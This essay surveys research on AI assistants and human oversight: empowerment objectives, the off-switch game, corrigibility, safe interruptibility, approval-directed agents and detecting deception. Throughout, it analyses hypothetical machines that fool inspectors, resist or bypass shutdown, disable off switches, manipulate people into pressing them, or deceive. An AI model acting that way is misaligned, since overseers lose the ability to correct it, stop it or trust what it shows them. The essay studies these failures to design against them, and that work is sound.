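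Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model without knowing which was which. The untrained version's suggestions were limited to 20 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process. The trained assistant was preferred by 78% of the participants. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. Some of this advantage may come from making shorter and fewer suggestions, though in tests with simulated programmers, the method also beat assistants trained to write suggestions of a fixed length. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ a good deal from ordinary software.

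This assistant predicts behavior and has a rule for when to stop. The rule improves on acting on every prediction because it leaves uncertain choices to the user. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could carry out actions their users would predictably take. But if SleepWalk followed this rule, it would leave the procrastinator's unusual decisions alone and still open the video app every evening at nine.

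### Useless options and unwanted ones

Empowerment gives every option the same value. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how badly this can go wrong. In one example, a person has one of four possible goals and three moves to reach it, and an assistant chooses what the person's controls will do.

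With one setting, the controls operate seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each of the three moves, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the other setting, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or not at all, which allows 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the useless switches. Adding more switches or moves can widen this gap in empowerment without limit.

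Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if the person ignored the switches. But suppose someone swapped the wires on working controls, so that trying for each goal brought about a different one. The person's choices would still fully determine what happened, and an observer could still tell from the result which goal they had pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure based only on that kind of information can distinguish the working controls from the swapped ones.

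Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that includes goals without guessing which one a person has. For every goal on a long list, the assistant estimates the probability C that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

power = log2 Σ C²

The sum is over all the goals on the list, and Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2. In the terms used earlier, the assistant keeps a planner but pairs it with every reward function on the list instead of looking for the true one. It can therefore account for human mistakes. Suppose someone chooses from a menu by the exponential rule with β = 2, where the option they want is worth 1 and the others 0.

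| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

Plain empowerment always increases with the number of options, while this measure is highest at about six. However, the assistant again depends on an assumption about how people choose, which may be wrong. It also needs the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving that list from language models, which have learned from human text what people in general tend to want. Their proposal therefore still uses information about human wants, though not about what the individual wants.

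Some people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Parents have far fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from becoming parents. Similarly, Leo would like to eat fewer potato chips. An assistant that maximized his empowerment would keep an open bag within his reach, because then he could either eat the chips or leave them.

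Heitzig and Potham's measure handles Leo better. If he always finishes an open bag, his chance of eating the chips is 1 and his chance of leaving them is 0, which gives him a power of 0 bits. If the chips are in a locked cupboard and he has the key, he might have a 90% chance of achieving either goal, which raises his power to 0.70 bits. The assistant would therefore lock the cupboard and give Leo the key.

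Other people want something done, not just made possible. Suppose Ines asks an assistant to buy her a nonrefundable train ticket to one of six cities. Until it does, she can still go to any of them, so her empowerment is 2.58 bits. Afterward she can go to only one, so her empowerment is zero. An assistant that maximized empowerment would keep putting off the purchase. One that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would eventually buy the ticket, because otherwise she couldn't achieve her goal, but it might ask her to confirm the order first. In one of their examples, a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time has to confirm once.

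The same measure gives a mixed result for corrigibility. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant would usually let people pause it, but would try to prevent them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help. They also expect it might mislead people about one another if false beliefs made cooperation easier.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also empower its user by taking options away from somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with boxes and walls. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

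| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are clear. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

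Empowering the user still harmed many bystanders. In one layout, the assistant left a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because moving it would never have helped the user. Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it on 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Designers also have to decide how much weight each person should get, and the empowerment measure doesn't determine those weights.

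### Inspecting a system that knows what you like

All of these assistants still represent something about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to work on advanced AI that doesn't. They use "human models" to mean anything a system learns about what people prefer, approve of or tend to do. A system that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a plan counts as having one, even if it has no variables for beliefs or desires. Their proposal would therefore exclude many behavior predictors as well as mental-state models.

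Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers should trust this result more if the system has no model of people. If it models what people approve of, a design may look good because it is good or because the system has learned what looks good to inspectors.

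Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose good designs pass inspection 90% of the time. If a system knows nothing about the inspectors, its bad designs pass only by accident, say 10% of the time. If it knows their tastes, 80% of its bad designs might pass.

| System | Good designs before inspection | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a design that passes is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't model people | 50% | 10% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% |
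| models people, but designs no better | 50% | 80% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53% |
| models people and designs much better | 90% | 80% | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.08) = 91% |

In the second row, inspection is almost worthless. The third row is a reply to the argument, because knowing how far people will walk to a station is useful for designing a good network. But in that row inspection raises confidence only from 90% to 91%, so the developers would be relying almost entirely on the system's competence and good intentions, which the inspection was supposed to check.

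If developers reject designs that look bad and adjust the system until its designs look good, they may gradually select for a system that fools them, even if it has no model of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than it would be in a system that models humans, because it acts only when developers revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system that solves abstract puzzles will just solve them badly, but one with an accurate model of human preferences might pursue what people most want to avoid. A system that understands people could also manipulate them or hide its actions more easily. This argument is sound but limited, because o3 persuaded many people while asking hardly any questions about what they knew or wanted. They add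 that criminals or rival systems could threaten the things an AI system knows we value, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant also list difficulties with avoiding human models. A system that could prove theorems or build things atom by atom wouldn't obviously lead to a good future, because people would still have to turn what they want into tasks that don't mention people. Written specifications tend to leave out things people care about, which is why researchers started training systems on human feedback. Information about people is hard to keep out of a task, since even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and a transit network is built for human passengers. Systems that model people may also work better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all,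 and should decide early which to do.

### What oversight teaches a system

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that a system needs a lot of information about what people want to be useful, and that a system with that information already understands people well. He and Garrabrant discussed the proposal again in 2021, and much of their conversation was about human oversight.

If engineers judge only whether a bridge design holds the required load, their feedback contains little information about the engineers themselves. If they also judge how the system reasoned, the system can learn what they notice and what they approve of. Shah guessed that this kind of oversight might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. For a marketing system it would add almost nothing, because the task already requires so much knowledge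 of people. Developers who wanted to keep a system from learning about people would have to give up supervising its reasoning. Shah thought such supervision could make AI much safer, so giving it up would be a serious loss.

By then Garrabrant's main argument had become that a ban on all reasoning about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. He thought that with 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was doing so for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them. The experiments with probes give his argument some support, since probes can often detect that a model represents a person's beliefs or intentions but can't show what the model will do with that information.

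Shah agreed that a physics system without human models would be less risky if it was only somewhat more intelligent than people. He was more worried about a far more intelligent one. If it tried to gain more resources, it would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled them, and it could do so quickly without having learned to help them. He also thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant claimed only that the risks of his approach were different enough to justify exploring it, not that it would probably succeed. They agreed that developers could reasonably favor tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing.

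### After training on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. AI companies have since trained their general-purpose assistants on enormous amounts of human text. These models can track what characters in simple stories believe, although nobody gave them variables for beliefs. Even if designers don't add an explicit model of an assistant's users, they can't assume that it has no implicit one.

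Removing an implicit model would be difficult too, because the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues linked to mental states seem to serve other functions. Even Ellis and colleagues' assistant, which never tries to infer a programmer's goal, relies on a language model trained on human text to recognize when the programmer has a decision to make.

The proposal is still practical for specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, a task that requires no information about people. For general-purpose assistants, the argument about inspection is more useful than the ban. Developers can make their checks depend less on what looks good to people. For example, they could test each transit design in a simulation of passenger traffic that the AI system has never had access to. If the simulation passed 90% of good designs and only 10% of bad ones, however convincing they looked,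 the chance that a passing design was good would rise from 53% back to 90%. But someone would still have to decide what the simulation should measure, and a network with short waiting times might not be the one residents want.

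## The off-switch game: when a machine should let itself be shut down

People can correct an assistant that has misjudged what they want only if it lets them. But a machine with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that a robot with the right kind of model of a person would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. Other researchers have tried to get the same result without modeling people.

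### Acting, stopping or asking

The robot in the game can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and the person knows which. Switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, the other two options are worth

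acting = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot waits because this person will press the switch only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, then

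waiting = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This exceeds 4 only if e is below 0.3, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. With these payoffs, a robot that leans toward acting will wait only for someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
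|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot thinks it has nothing left to learn, so it gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, even if the person never makes mistakes. Sometimes it is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot would also see no reason to wait for a sensible adult's decision.

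Their more general result drops the assumption that every mistake is equally likely. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

benefit of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow the action for each extra unit of value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot benefits from waiting when it is unsure of the action's value and the person's choices depend strongly on that value.

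### Why a forecast of the button is not enough

If a storm replaced the person and cut the robot's power 30% of the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than acting. The faultless person also stops the robot 30% of the time, so a system that predicted only how often the robot would be stopped would make the same forecast in both cases, although waiting is worth 7 with the person and 2.8 with the storm. The robot defers to the person because it treats their choice as evidence of what they want, and the forecast doesn't include that link between choices and wants.

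Predicting human behavior in more detail wouldn't give a robot a reason to let itself be shut down. A robot with a fixed goal might learn exactly which situations lead people to press the switch, and it could use that knowledge to act when nobody was likely to interfere.

The game uses a simple model of the person that includes what they want and how often they choose wrongly, but not what they believe, because the designers assume the person knows everything relevant. The designers also have to assume that people usually press the switch for good reasons. A record of presses can't establish this, just as behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants.

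Designers can't solve the problem of overconfidence by making the robot as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot defer more but also made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. If the robot has other ways to learn what people want, it may have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

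*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can't become sure of a person's goal by watching an action that would also be best for another goal, even if the person acts perfectly. The remaining uncertainty could keep the robot willing to listen, but could also prevent it from helping well.

### Errors in the robot's model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far. When people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model can serve them better than one that always obeys. In simulations, the robot with the correct model obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

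The advantage depends on whether the model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose Ines can take a cheap, fast train, an expensive, slow one, or a third halfway between them in both price and speed. She orders a ticket for the third because it is quiet. No combination of preferences about price and speed makes that train the best choice, so a robot that models only those preferences will overrule her. In the simulations, robots missing such features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features when in doubt.

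They also suggest a test for robots that infer whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot should follow almost any first order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. The designers can have it obey ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this protected robots whose models lacked features and didn't reduce the others' performance in the long run.

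A programming error can defeat both the model and the test. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot with a 10% chance of having the wrong sign in its reward function. One route is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, depending on a preference the robot is unsure about, and a safe route is always worth 1. If the sign is wrong, the robot calculates that the first route is worth either 2 or 54. It takes that route whatever the person orders, and ignores an order to shut down on the way. The robot is still unsure about the person's preference, in line with the recommendation drawn from the off-switch game, but it treats the sign as certain to be correct.

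The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time. A loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5 points, and the robot can never earn more than 2, so no strategy gives the person a positive result on average. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe route and shut down any robot that leaves it, which earns 0.9 on average. But hard-coding obedience also fails if a faulty robot can bypass the place where people can stop it.

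Carey also describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It therefore predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes a check on its predictions, but it always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

Carey concludes that a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, should watch for shutdown orders and override everything else. The robot's other goals should give it no reason to remove the module. This seems right, because people most need an off switch when another part of the system has failed, so the switch should work even if the robot's model of people is wrong.

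### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which operating system version the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

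| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The code would be worth −1 on average to people with version 1.0, who should refuse it, and 2 to people with version 2.0, who should agree. The average result is 1. But if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, people can infer from the question that the code is modern. Only those with version 2.0 will then agree, and the average rises to 1.75.

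In this example, the person and the assistant have the same goal, and the person is perfectly rational. Even so, under the best plan for both, the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch. When it runs legacy code on version 2.0, it does something the person would have stopped if they had also had the assistant's information.

Giving people more information can make the assistant ask less. Another version of the example has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant's best plan is to ask every time if the person knows only the first digit, but to run one kind of code without asking if the person knows the full number. The extra information raises the average result from 1 to 1.33 but leaves the person with less control.

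If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, it can always ask without making the result worse. Partial communication doesn't guarantee this, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes its best plan from always asking to almost never asking. If instead the person can tell the assistant everything they know, there is a best plan in which the assistant never asks.

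People may also fail to consider why the assistant is asking. In that case, more information can lead them to worse decisions, so an assistant that fully shared their goals could have a reason to keep them less informed. Garber and colleagues prove this only for small, artificial games. But the problem is familiar, because an AI system that has read a million lines of code often can't tell its user everything relevant.

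A press of the off switch is also harder to interpret when the person has only partial information. They may stop an action because it is bad or because they haven't seen why it is good, and the robot needs some account of what they believe to tell the difference. Designers who train systems on ratings face the same problem when raters see only part of what happened.

### Off switches without a model of the person

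In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) instead set out to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, builds other machines only if they also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. A fixed reward for shutting down won't achieve this. If the reward is too small, the machine has a reason to avoid being shut down, and if it is too large, the machine has a reason to get people to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously.

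A method called *utility indifference*, from Armstrong's earlier work, adjusts the reward so that a press makes no difference to the machine:

compensation = expected reward if nobody presses − expected reward for shutting down

If a machine expects 4 points from doing its job and 0 from shutting down, it gets 4 extra points when someone presses the off button. It then has no reason to try to make a press more or less likely. The method requires a forecast of the machine's rewards and a way to detect the press, but no account of why someone pressed the button.

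Its weakness is that the machine plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it will earn 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the machine values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to managing the news, which means acting as if arranging not to hear about a loss prevented it.

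The same flaw would encourage bad gambles in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot can either propose the usual action to a faultless person or take another action that is certain to be worth 8. Proposing the usual action is worth 7 on average, so the robot that models the person takes the certain 8. The indifferent machine considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button, where the proposed action is always worth 10, so it proposes the action.

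The indifferent machine also won't try to keep the switch working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't spend even a little extra time programming the machinery to stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation cancels the penalty for failing to stop.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers machines that learn by trial and error. In one example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A different robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

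"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior, not as part of the world it is learning about. Q-learning, a common learning method, already does this in effect, because it values a situation by the best action available there, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates, but a small change to the formula fixes this.

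These methods guarantee that interruptions eventually stop affecting what the robot learns to do, but the designers must limit interruptions early on so that the robot can explore. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers particular algorithms, not every system a company might deploy. Even when the method works perfectly, the robot learns nothing from the interruptions, so it will keep going out in the rain however many times someone carries it back.

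More recent proposals address some of these failures:

- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has a machine value each action by the reward it would expect if it could block all corrections for free. Actually blocking one then gains it nothing. The method works with almost any goal, and an extension covers new machines that it builds. But such a machine has little reason to prepare for a correction, so it might start digging up a road an hour before someone tells it to stop.
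- The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so they have no reason to pay for a longer one. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can hurt performance, and that such a machine would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were certain.
- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where a machine can shut down or tamper with its rewards. Its alternative ranks goals in strict order, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure of safety.
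- Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, would give a machine the goal of being shut down. If it learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. It could also manipulate people into switching it off, though Goldstein thinks this risk is manageable.

These designs all work without a model of why a person wants the machine to stop. That makes them more reliable than the off-switch game when the model of the person is wrong, but the machine learns nothing from a stop order about what to do next time. An assistant could combine the two approaches, using a verified module to make it stop and a separate model of the user to decide when to ask and what to change after the user stops it.

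### Predicting approval

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design that predicts people but doesn't infer their goals. His *approval-directed agent*, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Hugh wants to switch him off, Arthur doesn't resist, because he predicts that Hugh would give resistance a low rating.

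In principle, this could work even when Arthur is certain that his plan is good. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 99% sure of its plan stops waiting for the person's decision if the person makes mistakes more than 1% of the time. But Arthur stops if he predicts that Hugh would disapprove of his continuing, even if Hugh is wrong about the plan. SleepWalk predicts what its user will do next and does it for them. If Arthur considered opening the video app at nine, he would instead predict how the procrastinator would rate that after some thought.

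Christiano expects the design's failures to be mild. If Hugh is tired and rates everything carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against Hugh. But Arthur can act only on plans whose merits Hugh can recognize. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that look good to Hugh, even if Arthur could find better ones.

The ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur must cross a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best choice a 1 and every other choice a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so he crosses. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 because it adds only a few minutes, and gives a fatal crossing 0, Arthur takes the detour.

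A more serious objection is that Arthur may search through so many actions that he finds one whose description fools Hugh. Christiano proposes making Hugh smarter as Arthur gets smarter, and having Hugh approve Arthur's reasoning as well as his actions. But Hugh has to be able to keep up, and reviewing Arthur's reasoning gives Arthur more information about what Hugh notices, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about this kind of oversight.

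Arthur also may not be able to avoid modeling Hugh's mind. Nobody has a record of how Hugh would rate most actions after considering them at length, so Arthur would have to extrapolate from ratings of other actions. An implicit model of what Hugh believes and wants would probably help with this. Christiano's design neither requires such a model nor prevents one from forming.

### Deception without beliefs

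A machine that obeys every order to stop could still mislead people so that they never give one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats obeying shutdown requests and not preventing them as separate problems, and requires only that machines not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. Soares and colleagues include honesty in corrigibility, but warn against simply adding a penalty for deception, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A machine that still benefited from misleading people would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover.

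To rule out deception, designers first have to say what it is. Most definitions refer to false beliefs, which seems to require a mental-state model. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward had developed with others and that refers only to behavior. Under this definition, A deceives B about a statement if three things are true:

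1. A intentionally causes B's decision.
2. B believes the statement, and it is false.
3. A doesn't believe the statement.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the statement was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

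In their first game, an army is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak army but can't see which kind it faces. The army gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and another 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army therefore gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends.

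This meets the definition because the opponent acts as though the army were strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. The weak army defends in order to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and earn 3 if the opponent were certain not to attack. This analysis does not depend on what goes on inside the opponent.

A behavior predictor could apply the same test if it could predict what people would do after seeing the truth. That is hard to predict, because successful deception keeps people from seeing the truth. The designers would also have to choose which statements to test. And the definition misses false beliefs that don't affect any decision. If an assistant falsely tells someone that a lost friend is living happily abroad, the person may do nothing differently, but most of us would still call it deception.

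Sahbane and colleagues compared this test with a simpler approach that doesn't refer to belief. They trained the army as if its actions couldn't influence its opponent, and it learned to be honest. But in a second game, one player could earn points only by telling another which of three numbers to bet on. That player learned nothing when trained the same way, because it had no reason to communicate. A program that checked each strategy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones found the best honest strategy in both games. The games were small enough for the program to check every case, which would be impossible in a real conversation. Still, they illustrate the problem with banning influence, since teaching and warning people are also ways to influence them.

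Manipulation is harder to define, because it's possible to manipulate someone with true statements. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews the definitions its author could think of and argues that none is very promising. Designers might do better to avoid a definition and have the assistant predict whether its user would object if they saw a full account of what it was doing and why. The assistant would then drop any plan it expects the user to object to.

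This test has advantages. It would rule out hiding a failed installation, and it could allow an assistant to help with a surprise party. It would also cover manipulation by true statements, since people often object when they learn why someone chose to tell them one thing and leave out another. The assistant would only be predicting behavior, so nobody would have to define a false belief.

But requiring a "full" record doesn't entirely remove the need to know what the user believes. A complete record may be too long to read, and shortening it fairly requires knowing what the user has misunderstood. The assistant could also change what its user objects to, much as a feed can change what people want. After weeks of flattery, a user might read the whole record and see nothing wrong with it.

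The training data would also be skewed, because people object to the deceptions they discover, and a predictor trained on ordinary complaints would learn mostly about clumsy deceptions. A company could correct for this by showing the complete record to a random sample of consenting users, having an independent expert explain it, and training the predictor on the users' reactions. The assistant would still not need a variable for belief, but the expert would have to work out what each user had wrongly believed.
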